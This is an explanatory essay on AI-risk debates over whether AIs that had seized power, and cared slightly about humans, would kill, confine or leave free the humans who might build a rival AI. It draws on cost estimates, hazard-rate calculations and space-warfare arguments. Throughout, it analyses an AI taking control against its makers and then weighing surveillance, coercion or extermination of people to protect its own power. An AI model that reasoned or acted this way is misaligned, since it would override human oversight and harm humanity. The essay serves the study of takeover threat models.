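# Would AIs that care slightly about humans tolerate the risk that humans build a rival AI?

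## AIs in power and humans who could build another

AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which AI systems seize control of the world against the intentions of the people who built them. Writers on AI risk disagree about what would happen to humans afterwards. Some expect the AIs to kill everyone. Others reply that the AIs might care about humans slightly, and that this could be enough for them to spare humans, who need only a small share of what the AIs would own. One difficulty for this hopeful view is that humans could threaten the AIs even if they used few resources. Humans would already have built one powerful AI, and if left free they might some day build another, which could take things from the AIs in charge or destroy them. AIs that cared slightly about humans would have to either live with that risk or restrict people enough to end it.

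No AI system holds decisive power over the world in December 2026, and considering this question does not require believing that one ever will. In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research gives a usable definition of takeover: AIs have seized effectively all the power of Earth-originating civilisation, and did not get it by trading with humans and keeping their side of the deals. He excludes cases where digital successors of humans, such as emulated minds, keep an appreciable share. Humans who survived such a takeover could not vote the AIs out or beat them in a war. An *incumbent AI* is one that holds this kind of power, alone or jointly with others. A *rival AI* is a new powerful AI, built by humans, that could take resources or control from the incumbents.

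### Why powerless humans still matter

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, states the worry most plainly in *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023). He argues that an AI completely indifferent to humans would kill them for resources, since there is energy in living things and in the sunlight they depend on. It would also have a second reason to kill them, he adds, because a humanity that has just built one superintelligence (an AI far more capable than people at almost every intellectual task) could build another if nobody stopped it. The new superintelligence might stand a chance against the first, even if humans by themselves would not.

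The inference is hard to fault as far as it goes, because the incumbent's existence proves that human knowledge and industry were once enough to build such an AI. But people built it with chip factories, power stations and data centres, all of which the incumbents would control after a takeover. Humans who kept the textbooks but lost the factories would be much worse placed to build another than their predecessors were. They would also have to build a more capable AI than the original, because the incumbent could go on improving while they worked. Humans are a possible source of rivals, as Soares argues, but how likely a dangerous rival is, and how soon it could appear, depends a good deal on what the incumbents have let people keep.

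Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the institute, discuss the threat from a rival in *Instrumental Convergence*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Instrumental convergence is the tendency of very different final goals to lead to the same intermediate steps, as drivers bound for different cities all stop for fuel. Soares and Yudkowsky argue that one of those steps is keeping competitors from coming into existence, because a competing superintelligence might force the existing one to share the universe's resources or might destroy it. They think the same reasoning would apply to several AIs that had already divided the universe among themselves and did not want to share it with a newcomer.

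Dividing resources with a rival would matter most to an AI with open-ended preferences, meaning ones that more matter and energy would always satisfy better. An AI whose preferences could be fully satisfied might give up a few thousand galaxies and lose almost nothing it cared about. But being destroyed would prevent either kind of AI from doing anything it still hoped to do.

Yudkowsky and Soares also call preventing competitors an urgent goal, with a deadline that the AI doesn't control and that could push a young AI to act too early. That urgency applies mostly around the time of the takeover, when other laboratories may be close to building their own superintelligence. Once an AI has taken power, the problem is less a race than a continuing risk that humans will build a rival, which lasts as long as there are free humans.

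### Two ways to remove the threat

In the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares describe two ways an AI could permanently end the threat from rival AIs. It could permanently remove humanity's ability to create powerful competitors, or it could become so powerful that no future superintelligence could even slightly inconvenience it. They add that the second may be impossible if defending against some attacks always takes resources.

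AIs in power could stop humans from building a rival without killing them, for example by taking away their computers, though Soares thinks killing people would be much easier than monitoring them while they try to evade detection. If the AIs leave humans alive, they may have to keep restricting them. But AIs strong enough that no human-built AI could hurt them would have no safety reason to interfere with human research, chips or anything else, so they could tolerate humans building one.

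It is hard to say how strong an incumbent AI would need to be to tolerate the risk of a rival. Its *lead* is its advantage in computing power, technology and territory over anything humans could build. In the comments under Ajeya Cotra's *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover* (2022), readers disagreed about how much safety such a lead would provide. One held that an AI with far more computing power than anyone could assemble on Earth would not have to stop humans from building computers, because it could easily defeat any AIs they trained. Another agreed that the gap would be enormous but was still uneasy. This commenter thought an army of a billion would hardly notice a hundred soldiers, but was less sure that an AI with a trillion times its enemy's computing power could be as relaxed. That unease is reasonable, because no one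 has observed a conflict between two superintelligences, and computing power may not work like numbers of soldiers. For example, the smaller side might find a weapon that is easy to make and hard to stop.

*Residual risk* is the chance that humans still build a rival AI that does serious damage to the AIs in power, despite those AIs' precautions. It can be small because humans are unlikely to build a rival, or because any rival they built could do little harm. Yudkowsky and Soares's standard, under which no rival could cause even a slight inconvenience, is stricter than a residual risk of zero because it also rules out minor trouble. It is disputed whether an AI that cared at all about humans would settle for less, accepting a large but imperfect lead and some residual risk.

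The AIs' lead over humans also changes with time. Vladimir Nesov, a writer on the forum LessWrong, argues in *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* (2025) that once AIs have a strong enough advantage over humanity, including over any dangers it may pose in future, they can keep it alive and well while giving up little. He places the risk of catastrophe or extinction earlier, in a transitional period before the AIs' advantage is overwhelming, which he thinks may last longer than people usually expect. In one of his scenarios, the AIs of that period can already develop technology without human help but do not know how to make a superintelligence that is safe for anybody, so they try to enforce a lasting pause on more capable AI. Those AIs would have a motive to restrict humans while humans still had powerful AIs of their own to fight with.

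### Dead, restricted or free

An AI has *partial care* if it gives a small but positive weight to what happens to humans, compared with everything else it wants. Soares says explicitly that his argument that an AI would have reason to kill humans does not cover such an AI. He adds that getting an AI to care even a tiny bit would be almost as hard as solving all of alignment, the problem of making AIs want what their makers intend.

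Suppose the AIs in power care slightly about humans. Greenblatt thinks that an extremely small motivation could be enough to keep people alive through the AIs' industrial expansion, which would otherwise kill them as a by-product. But he does not expect it to prevent much of the killing that helps AIs gain or keep power, and he notes that an AI without total dominance might improve its odds of staying in power by exterminating most people. Since a rival would threaten their power, AIs that would readily give up a little sunlight to keep humans alive could still be unwilling to risk humans building one. Nesov suggests that people would probably not let a civilisation of intelligent octopuses die out if saving it took trivial resources and was completely safe. The AIs' situation does not meet the second condition, because free humans who know how to build AIs could build a rival.

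Participants in this debate often fail to distinguish three outcomes. The AIs may kill all or most humans. They may let humans live under *restriction*, which is any limit the AIs in power put on humans to keep them from building a rival AI. Or they may leave humans free and accept the risk that they build a rival. If keeping humans alive takes almost no resources, that is a reason to expect even slightly caring AIs to spare them, but the AIs might still restrict them.

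This distinction came up in the comments on Soares's post. Replying to a commenter, he agreed that he should not predict humanity's death if he meant that the AIs would confine humans to the solar system and hold them forever to a low level of technology. He gave that outcome a low probability. The commenter had meant a milder one, in which humans get a small share of the universe's resources and are not necessarily confined or held to low technology, because an AI would need few resources to avoid imposing either limit.

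Some restrictions are much harsher than others. *Coercion* means restricting people against their will, by force, threat or confinement. If an incumbent offers people long lives and great wealth in exchange for giving up AI research, and they freely agree, it restricts them without coercing them. Locking up a programmer who turned the offer down would be coercion.

Humans could also be permanently less powerful than AIs without being restricted. In the future that Nesov calls permanent disempowerment, humanity survives and may live very well, but it gets only a tiny part of the universe and never catches up with the AIs that run the rest. Nesov holds that one of a superintelligence's aims could be to avoid coercing people. He compares life under it to life under the laws of physics, which govern everything people do without coercing anyone's will. An incumbent with that aim would have a reason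 to leave the programmer alone, but it might still allot humanity too little matter and energy for anyone to build much of a rival. Under the definition above, that is a restriction only if the incumbent keeps the share small in order to prevent rivals.

An AI in power could end the threat of a rival by editing the wish to build AI out of every human mind. Whether humans would survive this depends on how death is defined. Greenblatt counts as death any change that an AI makes to a person without informed consent, if the person would consider it as bad as dying or if it turns them into somebody extremely different. Under this definition, a deep enough edit would count as death even if people's bodies stayed alive. Greenblatt does not count uploading, the transfer of a mind to a computer, as death if the person agrees to it or would agree on reflection. Soares would not call it survival if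 an AI replaced humanity with an improved imitation.

### The debate since 2022

Cotra's post described how training AI with human feedback on many kinds of task, then a plausible method, could end in a takeover. Her readers went on to argue about whether the victorious AIs would need to kill people or only to keep them from making more AIs. Commenting on Soares's 2023 post, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano put the chance that a takeover kills billions nearer to 50 percent than to 99. He argued that sparing humans would take so few resources that even a tiny preference for or against their survival would decide the matter, though he allowed that a weak AI might find it hard to stop humans from threatening it without killing them. Soares replied that he had not thought much about the question, and that he expected a single AI to gain a decisive advantage too quickly for long fights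 over resources. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024), Yudkowsky rejected the argument that AIs would spare humans because doing so takes so little. He compared asking a superintelligence to leave Earth its sunlight to asking a man with $170 billion for $77, which the man refuses. He and Soares published their book in September 2025. Discussing it on the podcast Clearer Thinking, Soares argued that slight departures from what people want, in a small AI still in training, can become very large once the AI is more capable, which would make it risky to rely on a trace of kindness lasting. Nesov and Greenblatt, also writing in 2025, both gave slight care more credit. Nesov thought that humanity would probably survive without power. Greenblatt guessed that a takeover would kill about half of the people then living, in expectation, with roughly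 a one-in-four chance of extinction.

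## What it costs an AI to leave humans free

The argument that AIs would spare humans usually starts from how few of their resources this would take. Writers measure that amount against different totals. Yudkowsky uses the output of the Sun, and Greenblatt uses everything the AIs will ever own, which is at least 10²¹ times more. Comparing their figures requires a single unit, and the most useful one is the share of all the resources an incumbent AI could ever reach.

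Toby Ord, a philosopher then at Oxford, calculated that total in *The Edges of Our Universe* (2021). The expansion of space is speeding up, so even light leaving Earth today would never reach the most distant galaxies. Ord puts the limit at 16.5 billion light years. About 20 billion galaxies lie within it, containing between 10²¹ and 10²³ stars. Nesov uses a lower count of about 4 billion galaxies that AIs could colonise. The difference matters little here, because slower ships would reach fewer galaxies but lose about the same proportion of them to any delay.

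### The price of keeping humans alive

An AI that wanted all of the Sun's energy could surround the Sun with collectors (a Dyson sphere or swarm), and Earth would freeze unless they left a gap for sunlight. Yudkowsky estimates that the AI would lose 4.5 parts in ten billion of the Sun's output by leaving this gap. That is the fraction of sunlight that lands on Earth, calculated from the planet's radius and its distance from the Sun. Drescher (2026), in *Welfare Biology and AI*, gets nearly the same figure for collectors that can steer out of Earth's way. Collectors without engines would have to leave a whole ring empty because Earth moves around the Sun, and Drescher calculates that the AI would then lose about 4 parts in 100,000. Both calculations treat the Sun as a point, so real gaps would need to be wider.

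People need much less energy than the planet does. In *To a powerful AI, wouldn't preserving humans be a negligible expense?*, a page of the supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares note that a human body runs on about 100 watts, so 8 billion people need about 800 gigawatts. That is roughly one part in 200,000 of the sunlight that reaches Earth.

Each of these energy losses is a small share of what an AI could reach. The Sun is one of at least 10²¹ stars within reach, so an AI that gave up the whole Sun would lose at most one part in 10²¹. Earth receives about one two-billionth of the Sun's light.

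The AI would lose far more from delay. Factories and computers give off heat, and an AI that built them on Earth as fast as it could would eventually make the planet too hot for people. Drescher estimates that waste heat equal to 1 percent of Earth's sunlight would warm the planet by about 0.7 degrees Celsius. To keep people alive, the AI would have to build more slowly or move its industry into space sooner than it would like. Greenblatt guesses that this would delay its expansion by less than a month, and thinks the delay would very likely be less than a year. Christiano also guesses that the delay would be closer to a month than a year. He says it would be more like hours or days if the views of Soares's institute were right, but he finds those views implausible.

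Even a month's delay would lose the AIs some resources, because galaxies are continually moving out of reach. A probe that leaves a year later, at close to the speed of light, has about one light year less of range, so the radius of the reachable sphere shrinks by about one light year every year. That radius is about 16.5 billion light years, and volume grows with the cube of the radius, so the sphere loses about three parts in 16.5 billion of its volume each year, or one part in 5.5 billion. Ord's figure is one part in 5 billion, which he describes as three galaxies a year, or thousands of stars every second. At his rate, a month's delay loses about one part in 60 billion, roughly a quarter of a galaxy. Greenblatt thinks the AIs would lose well under a billionth of their resources, which looks safe, since losing a billionth would take five years.

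The yearly loss depends on some assumptions. Ord uses the standard model of cosmology, in which the universe's expansion keeps accelerating, and he ignores aliens. If other civilisations were also expanding, and kept whatever they reached first, the AI could claim only a smaller sphere. If neighbouring civilisations were a billion light years apart, a year's delay would lose the AI about one part in 300 million of that sphere, though a month's delay would lose it less than a billionth. Stars would also keep burning while the AI waited, but Ord points out that they will radiate less than a thousandth of their mass as light, so an AI with better ways of getting energy from matter would lose very little.

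Killing people could also give the AI some fuel. Soares, in *But why would the AI kill us?*, recalls that burning a square metre of the biosphere yields about ten times the energy that a square metre receives from sunlight in a day, though he says he hasn't checked the figure for years. The Sun emits more energy in a thousandth of a second than Earth receives from it in ten days. So the fuel could help only early on, by letting the AI build slightly faster, and Christiano calls it a rounding error compared with the delay.

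An AI could cut the delay by preserving less. Greenblatt thinks that protecting the Earth itself would take the most resources, though probably still under a billionth of what the AI has. Keeping people alive in shelters while the oceans boiled would take less. Keeping them only as uploads might take about a trillionth, which at Ord's rate is less than two days' delay. A commenter under *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* describes how a stingy superintelligence could use even less by letting everyone die and restarting humanity later from genetic data and internet archives.

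### The price of safety from humans

The discussion so far leaves out the danger that humans might build a rival AI. Christiano gives a figure for it. He thinks even a moderately advanced civilisation could spend much less than a trillionth of its resources and have much less than a one-in-a-billion chance of being seriously inconvenienced by humanity. He makes this claim only about very powerful AIs.

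To show how little a trillionth is, Christiano calculates that it comes to $100 a year for all of humanity. He thinks most societies would willingly spend far more than that on goals such as preserving the environment, treating fictional characters well, or respecting gods they are fairly sure don't exist.

Christiano does not derive his security estimate or describe the precautions. They might be defences so strong that the AI could ignore what people did, or close surveillance of everyone alive. Another commenter thought that an AI could spare the resources for several superintelligent AI police for every human. Christiano's estimate covers the resources the AI would need to keep itself safe, and the precautions might or might not leave people free.

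The two parts of the estimate also differ greatly in size. A one-in-a-billion chance of losing everything is an expected loss of a billionth of everything, a thousand times more than a trillionth. If serious inconvenience meant total defeat, and the real numbers were near Christiano's limits, almost all of the expected loss from leaving humans alive would come from the risk that remained after the precautions. Ord observes that a year's delay would be worth it if it improved a civilisation's chance of success by one part in 5 billion. By the same reasoning, an AI should be willing to wait five years to eliminate a one-in-a-billion chance of destruction.

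Christiano's limits may be generous, and serious inconvenience could be much milder than destruction. But he doesn't say whether he means the chance per year or the chance over the whole future, and the difference would matter a great deal to an AI that expected to last for billions of years.

Nesov also expects protection to take few resources if the AIs have a strong enough lead. He gives no number, but thinks that keeping humanity safe and well, and protecting everyone else from human mistakes, would take only a fraction of the resources the AIs had set aside for humanity. This is plausible for the ongoing work, because people with few resources should not need many guards. But Nesov assumes the strong lead and does not estimate how much risk would remain at any particular lead.

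The table converts the estimates into shares of what an incumbent could reach. Only the two energy figures are based on simple physics, and the others are their authors' guesses.

| What the AI pays for | Whose estimate | Share of reachable resources | What it prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunlight for Earth | Yudkowsky: 4.5 parts in ten billion of the Sun's output | Under 1 in 10³⁰ | Survival |
| Energy for 8 billion human bodies | If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: 800 gigawatts | Under 1 in 10³⁵ | Survival |
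| Delay to keep people physically alive | Greenblatt: probably under a month | Under 1 in 60 billion at Ord's rate | Survival |
| Preserving Earth | Greenblatt | Probably under 1 in a billion | Survival, with nature intact |
| Keeping people only as uploads | Greenblatt | About 1 in a trillion, perhaps less | Survival without a body |
| Everything the AI could gain by killing humans | Christiano | 1 in a billion to 1 in a trillion | Survival |
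| Precautions against humans | Christiano | Much less than 1 in a trillion, plus the remaining risk | The threat |
| Looking after humans, given a strong lead | Nesov: a fraction of humanity's allotment | No figure | Survival and some freedom; assumes the threat is manageable |

The table includes hardly anything that an AI would give up to leave humans free. Free people would want more than food and daylight, and their descendants might want to settle other stars. This would take relatively little matter and energy, since a whole galaxy for humanity is one part in 20 billion of the total, about as much as an AI would lose from three months' delay. However, people who owned a galaxy could build a much stronger rival AI than people who owned one planet. The more an AI gave humans, the more it would have to strengthen its defences or the more risk it would have to accept, and nobody has estimated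 by how much.

### The billionaire and the $77

An agent that can easily spare something may still not give it up. Yudkowsky gives the example of Bernard Arnault, the French luxury-goods magnate, refusing to part with $77, which is the same fraction of his $170 billion fortune as Earth's sunlight is of the Sun's output. In follow-up remarks, Yudkowsky narrowed the point of the comparison. Arnault could certainly spend $77 on an expensive cookie, but whether he did would depend almost entirely on whether he wanted to, and very little on his wealth. If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies similarly points out that most people could easily spare enough sugar to keep the nearest anthill well fed, but don't.

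Several readers thought Arnault was a poor example because he has given about $100 million to charity, over a million times more than $77. Anyone who predicted that such a rich man would give a little to the less fortunate would have been right. Yudkowsky's defenders answered that Arnault gives to causes he chooses, which don't include you.

Readers also argued about how many others would have the same claim. Giving $77 to every person alive would cost Arnault over $600 billion, more than three times his fortune, whereas an AI would only have to spare one Earth. One of Yudkowsky's defenders imagined a later AI replying that humans were just one of its many predecessors, and that if they got an Earth, every earlier generation of AIs would want one too. But as another reader pointed out, humans differ from the other predecessors because they started the whole process. They also already exist,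 so the AI has to decide what to do about them, even if it decides to let them die. And they would be asking to keep what they have, which people tend to grant more readily than a request for something new.

Yudkowsky's comparison succeeds against the idea it was aimed at, that the size of the solar system would protect people from an AI that didn't care about them. It is much weaker against partial care, since people do spend $77 on things they care about slightly. One of the replies, that an AI might care too little, is still a problem for partial care. An AI might be willing to pay a dollar to keep you alive, but in an economy that was taking the Earth apart for materials, breathable air and food would be expensive manufactured goods that a dollar would not buy.

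### When a billionth is too much

An AI that cares slightly about humans wouldn't necessarily give up a small share of its resources for them, although Christiano and Greenblatt expect it to. A billionth of the reachable universe is still about 20 galaxies, and the AI would have other uses for all of them. It could prefer a universe with humans to one without them, and still prefer having an extra galaxy to having humans.

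A commenter on Greenblatt's post imagines an AI that counts each human it kills as a loss of 1 and each star it uses for itself as a gain of 1,000. Killing everyone would be a loss of 8 billion, so the AI would leave people the Sun. The commenter thought it would also slow its industrial expansion to keep them alive, but Ord's figures imply that it would barely slow down. At least 6,000 stars become unreachable every second, and 8 billion is the value of 8 million stars, so the AI would let everyone die if saving them delayed its expansion by more than about twenty minutes.

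An AI that would sacrifice 8 million stars for humans cares about them at least somewhat. It lets them die because it puts a fixed value on them, and the universe is so large that even a short delay would lose it more than 8 million stars. An AI willing to give up a fixed fraction of its resources for humans would behave very differently, and a larger universe would only mean more resources for them. Both AIs could reasonably be described as caring slightly.

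Christiano's $100 example does not help much in deciding whether an AI's preference for human survival would grow with its resources. People who would give a trillionth of their income to a cause are giving up very little in absolute terms, so their choices don't show what they would do if that fraction amounted to a galaxy. His argument that even a tiny preference about human survival would decide the matter works if the preference grows with the AI's resources. If it doesn't, the number of stars the AI would give up matters as well as the fraction.

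### Impatience, races and neglect

Greenblatt has greater doubts about AIs that are securing their power, but he allows that an AI willing to give up a little for humans would also sometimes fail to save them from industrial expansion. One reason is impatience. Greenblatt's example is an AI that would count a month's delay as a loss of much more than a millionth of what it values. That is still very patient by human standards. Someone who discounted the future at 3 percent a year would count a month's delay as a loss of about a quarter of a percent, over a hundred million times the share of galaxies lost to the same delay. Greenblatt adds that impatient AIs would be less likely to take over and more likely to accept deals from humans.

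If several AIs were racing to expand and could not agree to slow down, one that paused even briefly to protect people might lose a substantial part of its resources to the rest. Christiano considers conflict between powerful AIs the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover. He explains that going a few days faster gains the AIs little as a group but can win one of them a far larger share. In such a race, the total number of galaxies lost to a delay would be a poor guide to what any single AI would do.

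The last of Greenblatt's exceptions is neglect. People and organisations almost never do a good job of very small tasks that need few resources and are unrelated to their other work, because the results don't justify the effort of arranging them. He suggests that AIs might do better, since they would already be managing an enormous industrial expansion. He thinks it plausible but unlikely that they would care slightly about humans and never get around to acting on it. He gives about an 85 percent chance that AIs would have some small motivation to keep humans alive, and about a 20 percent chance that exceptions like these would defeat it. That leaves a roughly 70 percent chance that the motivation exists and is enough.

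Neglect could also be gradual. Drescher points out that a swarm of solar collectors built to spare Earth would slowly begin to block its light as collectors failed and drifted, unless the AI kept maintaining it. Leaving people free would take more work, because a group secretly building a rival AI would try to evade inspection, unlike the collectors. An AI that cared only slightly might find it simpler to take away everyone's computers than to keep checking what people did with them.

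## How a small continuing risk adds up

An AI that held back its industry to keep people alive would face a one-time delay of a few weeks. If it also left them free, it would face the risk that they build a rival AI for as long as free humans existed. That risk could be negligible in any one year and still add up to a large one over the billions of years the AI plans for.

### From a yearly chance to a total

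The *hazard rate*, *h*, is the probability per year that a rival does the incumbent AI serious damage, given that this has not happened yet. If the rate is constant, the incumbent avoids this damage for one year with probability 1 − h and for T years with probability (1 − h)^T. For small h this is almost exactly e^(−hT), so the total chance of damage is about 1 − e^(−hT). When hT is well below 1, the total is close to hT. Once T is several times longer than 1/h, damage is nearly certain.

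Suppose the hazard h is one in a trillion per year. Over a period T of five billion years, roughly the time the Sun has left, hT is 0.005 and the total chance of damage is about 0.5 percent. The chance reaches 50 percent after about 690 billion years. Over 10³⁶ years, hT is 10²⁴ and damage is practically certain. Christiano's one-in-a-billion limit, if he meant it as a yearly figure, would allow a total chance of damage of more than 99 percent over the Sun's remaining life.

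The horizon of 10³⁶ years comes from the comments on Cotra's post. One reader proposed superintelligent police drones for every human. Another doubted that the drones could contain people for 10³⁶ years, a figure the commenter remembered as an estimate of how long life could last in the universe. The commenter suggested that in that time someone as gifted as Ramanujan, the largely self-taught Indian mathematician, might work out in their head how to program a powerful AI, tell others, and find somewhere to run it that the drones weren't tracking. People might also breed far more intelligent children, or discover something unexpected in physics.

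This objection shows that humans would get an enormous number of chances, but not how good any of them would be. The drones could also improve, at least until the AIs had nothing left to invent. Still, to keep the total risk under 1 percent for 10³⁶ years, a constant annual risk would have to be below one in 10³⁸, and it is hard to see how an AI could be confident the risk was that low without a proof that the attack was impossible. The problem is much easier if humans die out with the Sun, but the commenter thought that outcome would waste about as much value as immediate extinction.

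The philosopher David Thorstad uses similar mathematics for a different purpose in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (2022). In the simplest model he examines, every century has the same value v and carries the same risk r of ending everything, so the expected value of the future is v(1 − r)/r. The future is then worth as much as four centuries if the risk is 20 percent per century, and almost a thousand if it is 0.1 percent.

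In the model, halving the risk for a single century adds half a century to the expected length of the future, whatever the initial risk. Halving it in every century doubles the expected length. An incumbent with a hazard of one in a trillion a year would then gain about ten billion centuries. A patient AI would therefore care a great deal about permanently reducing the risk from humans, and very little about reducing it temporarily.

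### When the rate falls

A constant yearly risk, however low, eventually adds up to near certainty, but a falling risk may not. Suppose the risk starts at one in a million a year, a million times higher than in the example above, but halves every century. The first century contributes about 0.007 percent and each later century half as much as the one before, so the total never exceeds about 0.014 percent. An AI with an unlimited time horizon would be much safer with this falling risk than with a constant risk of one in a trillion a year.

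The rate also has to fall fast enough. If it dropped to half its starting value after one century, a third after two, a quarter after three, and so on, the total would keep growing without limit, although so slowly that it would hardly matter.

| Hazard per year | Total over 1 million years | Over 5 billion years | Over 10³⁶ years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million, constant | 63% | Practically certain | Practically certain |
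| 1 in a trillion, constant | 0.0001% | 0.5% | Practically certain |
| 1 in a million, then a half, a third, a quarter of that after successive centuries | 0.09% | 0.18% | 0.8% |
| 1 in a million, halving every century | 0.014% | 0.014% | 0.014% |

If the yearly hazard halves every century for a while and then stops falling, the AI is still doomed eventually, as it would be under a constant hazard. Starting from one in a million, the hazard would fall to about one in 10¹⁵ a year after 3,000 years. If it stayed there, the AI would be very safe for the life of the Sun but doomed over 10³⁶ years. So an AI that wanted to tolerate free humans for ever would need some reason to expect the hazard to keep falling.

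Writers on human extinction disagree about whether to expect anything similar for humanity. The *time of perils* hypothesis holds that risk is high for a few centuries and then drops to a low level for good. Thorstad thinks this is probably false. In his model, nearly all the value of the future depends on getting through the dangerous period quickly and on the risk afterwards being very low. A commenter on the forum version of his paper, *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, objected that even a risk of one in 10,000 per century, which the paper treats as low, would leave practically no chance of lasting ten billion years. The commenter found that absurd, because engineers routinely make failures thousands of times less likely, and a civilisation would be trying hard not to fail.

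The commenter's argument is stronger for AIs in power than for humanity. Humans have to manage risks from technologies that many competing groups control, whereas AIs in power would control the factories and could spend millions of years improving their defences. But once no improvements are left to make, this is no longer a reason to expect the yearly risk to fall.

The AI would also be unsure what its hazard rate was. Suppose it thinks there is a 50 percent chance that the rate is one in a billion a year and a 50 percent chance that humans can never hurt it. Averaging the two rates and treating the result as constant would give a total risk of 92 percent over five billion years. The correct total is just under 50 percent. It can never exceed 50 percent, because in half of the cases there is no danger, but that is still a large risk. Each year without harm is also slight evidence for the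 lower rate, so the AI's estimate of the hazard falls even if nothing in the world changes. The economist Martin Weitzman reached a parallel conclusion about uncertain discount rates, that the lowest plausible rate matters most over long periods. *The discount rate is not zero*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes wide agreement with something like it.

### If the AI discounts the future

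An AI that cared less about the distant future would worry less about a risk that takes billions of years to add up. Suppose it discounts at a rate δ, so that something t years away counts for e^(−δt) of its full value. If it expects a steady value of v per year forever, the whole future is worth v/δ. A constant hazard h of losing everything reduces that to v/(h + δ), so the expected share lost is h/(h + δ).

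If the hazard is one in a trillion a year and the discount rate is 3 percent a year, the AI expects to lose about one part in 30 billion of what it values. With the same hazard and a discount rate of one in a billion a year, it expects to lose about 0.1 percent. If it doesn't discount at all, δ is zero and the formula gives a loss of 100 percent.

Impatience therefore increases one of the two main losses from sparing humans, the loss from delay, and reduces the other, the expected loss from a rival. An AI that discounted the future at 3 percent a year would count a month's delay to keep people alive as a loss of a quarter of a percent, nearly a hundred million times its expected loss from the rival. The very patient AI would lose only about one part in ten billion from the delay, but would expect to lose millions of times more than that from leaving people free. It might readily save everyone's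 life but be very reluctant to let them keep computers they could use to build a rival.

Nobody knows which kind of AI to expect. In *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, Ord rejects discounting value merely because it comes later. He cites moral arguments for treating people equally whenever they live, and experiments in which people deciding for others were roughly indifferent to when a benefit arrived. An AI might not accept these arguments or share these preferences. Ord also prefers not to build a fixed hazard into the discount rate, since real hazards vary and depend on people's choices. The formula above does build in a fixed hazard, so it is a fair guide only for an AI whose precautions have stopped improving.

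### Trying, succeeding and doing harm

For a rival to do damage, humans have to try to build one, the attempt has to succeed, and the resulting AI has to be able to hurt an incumbent with a vast lead. The hazard rate is the number of attempts per year times the chance that an attempt succeeds times the chance that a success leads to serious damage. With one attempt a year and a one-in-a-million chance at each of the last two steps, the hazard is one in a trillion a year.

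Estimating the two chances separately, each for a typical case, would be a mistake. A group that got past superintelligent police would probably be unusually good at hiding, and its AI might have had a long time to prepare before anyone noticed it. The few attempts that succeed could therefore be far more likely to cause damage than an average project that nobody tried to stop.

Surveillance and limits on technology would reduce the first two factors but would also restrict people. The incumbent could let people build whatever they liked only if the last factor were practically zero. The dispute over how much a large lead protects an AI is about this last factor.

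### Could a much weaker rival do damage?

Two readers disagreed about this under Cotra's post. The one who doubted that a trillionfold advantage in computing power was enough later added that a weaker AI was unlikely to threaten the stronger one's existence. But this reader thought that, even without a threat to its existence, an AI would have reason to kill humans if it would lose more resources to the threat from them than it would use to kill them. The reader couldn't estimate that loss to within many orders of magnitude.

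The added point is a good argument if the AI loses nothing by killing people, but an AI that partly cares about them does lose something. Still, a rival could do serious damage without winning a war. Greenblatt expects the AI to lose less than a billionth of what it has by keeping people alive. If a rival destroyed a thousandth, that loss would be over a million times larger.

The most detailed argument that defenders have the advantage is about wars between galaxies. Millidge (2025), in *Space Warfare Seems Mostly Defense Dominant*, imagines two equally strong civilisations that each control a galaxy and have every technology that known physics allows. Their lasers would strike without warning, but over 2.5 million light years the attacker would have to aim at where its targets had been five million years before the beam arrived, so anything that moved unpredictably would be safe. Missiles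 could steer towards a moving target, but they would travel more slowly than light. The defender could have over a quarter of a million years of warning, and a small push would make them miss. Invasion ships would have to brake, and their exhaust would reveal them for thousands of years. Millidge, an AI researcher who says he is no physicist, concludes that an attacker would usually use more resources than it could hope to gain. He makes exceptions for attackers with ideological motives and defenders who have not prepared.

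A rival built by humans would be much weaker than the attacker in this scenario. But it would start inside the incumbent's territory, perhaps on the same planet, and most of the defender's advantages in Millidge's argument come from distance. Rob Wiblin, who presents the argument for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, says in *War in space* that an attacker would ideally establish self-replicating machines inside the defender's galaxy, where they could strike at short range. He thinks the defender could destroy them, but only with monitoring that worked almost perfectly even under bombardment. An incumbent living among free humans would need equally good monitoring, unless it had spread so widely that no local attack could do much harm.

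An AI that had just taken power would still have most of its computers on or near Earth, and would be closer to Millidge's unprepared defender than to his mature one. The hazard it faced could fall steeply as it moved into space. That would give it a reason to restrict humans at first, even if it intended to free them later.

Jordan Stone, a researcher at Imperial College London, once took the opposite view of space warfare. In *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future*, Stone (2025) points out that today's countries took thousands of years to create, and that nuclear weapons could destroy any of them within an hour. Stone infers that destructive power will exceed every defence once technology reaches its limits, so a new, hostile superintelligence would endanger an established one, particularly if the newcomer didn't mind dying. A commenter replied that all technologically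 mature civilisations would have similar knowledge, so an outsider could have an advantage only in territory it already held, and that an established civilisation could restore most local losses from backups elsewhere.

According to that reply, the incumbent's lead is also limited. Once the AI had discovered everything useful, humans or their AIs could in principle catch up in knowledge, and the incumbent would be ahead only in computing power and territory. That lead could still be overwhelming. In a follow-up, *Introduction to the Vulnerable Universe Hypothesis*, Stone changed sides and now expects basic physics to favour defenders, except against a few speculative attacks that might have no defence.

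### Attacks that stay dangerous

In If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that any lead could be complete, because some attacks may always take a lot of resources to defend against. A permanent loss of resources is easier to accept than a permanent chance of disaster. For example, Millidge thinks a cautious civilisation would give up some efficiency by keeping its habitats on random courses instead of gathering them around stars. It would gain fewer resources every year, but the losses would not build up towards total destruction. An AI that already took such precautions against aliens would need few extra resources to protect itself from humans.

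Vacuum decay, which the readers of Cotra's post call vacuum collapse, would be much worse. Empty space may not be in its lowest possible energy state. If it isn't, a violent enough event might tip a small region into a lower state, and the change would spread outwards at nearly the speed of light, altering the laws of physics and destroying everything it reached. No one could see it coming, and a weak rival that could start the process would do as much damage as a strong one.

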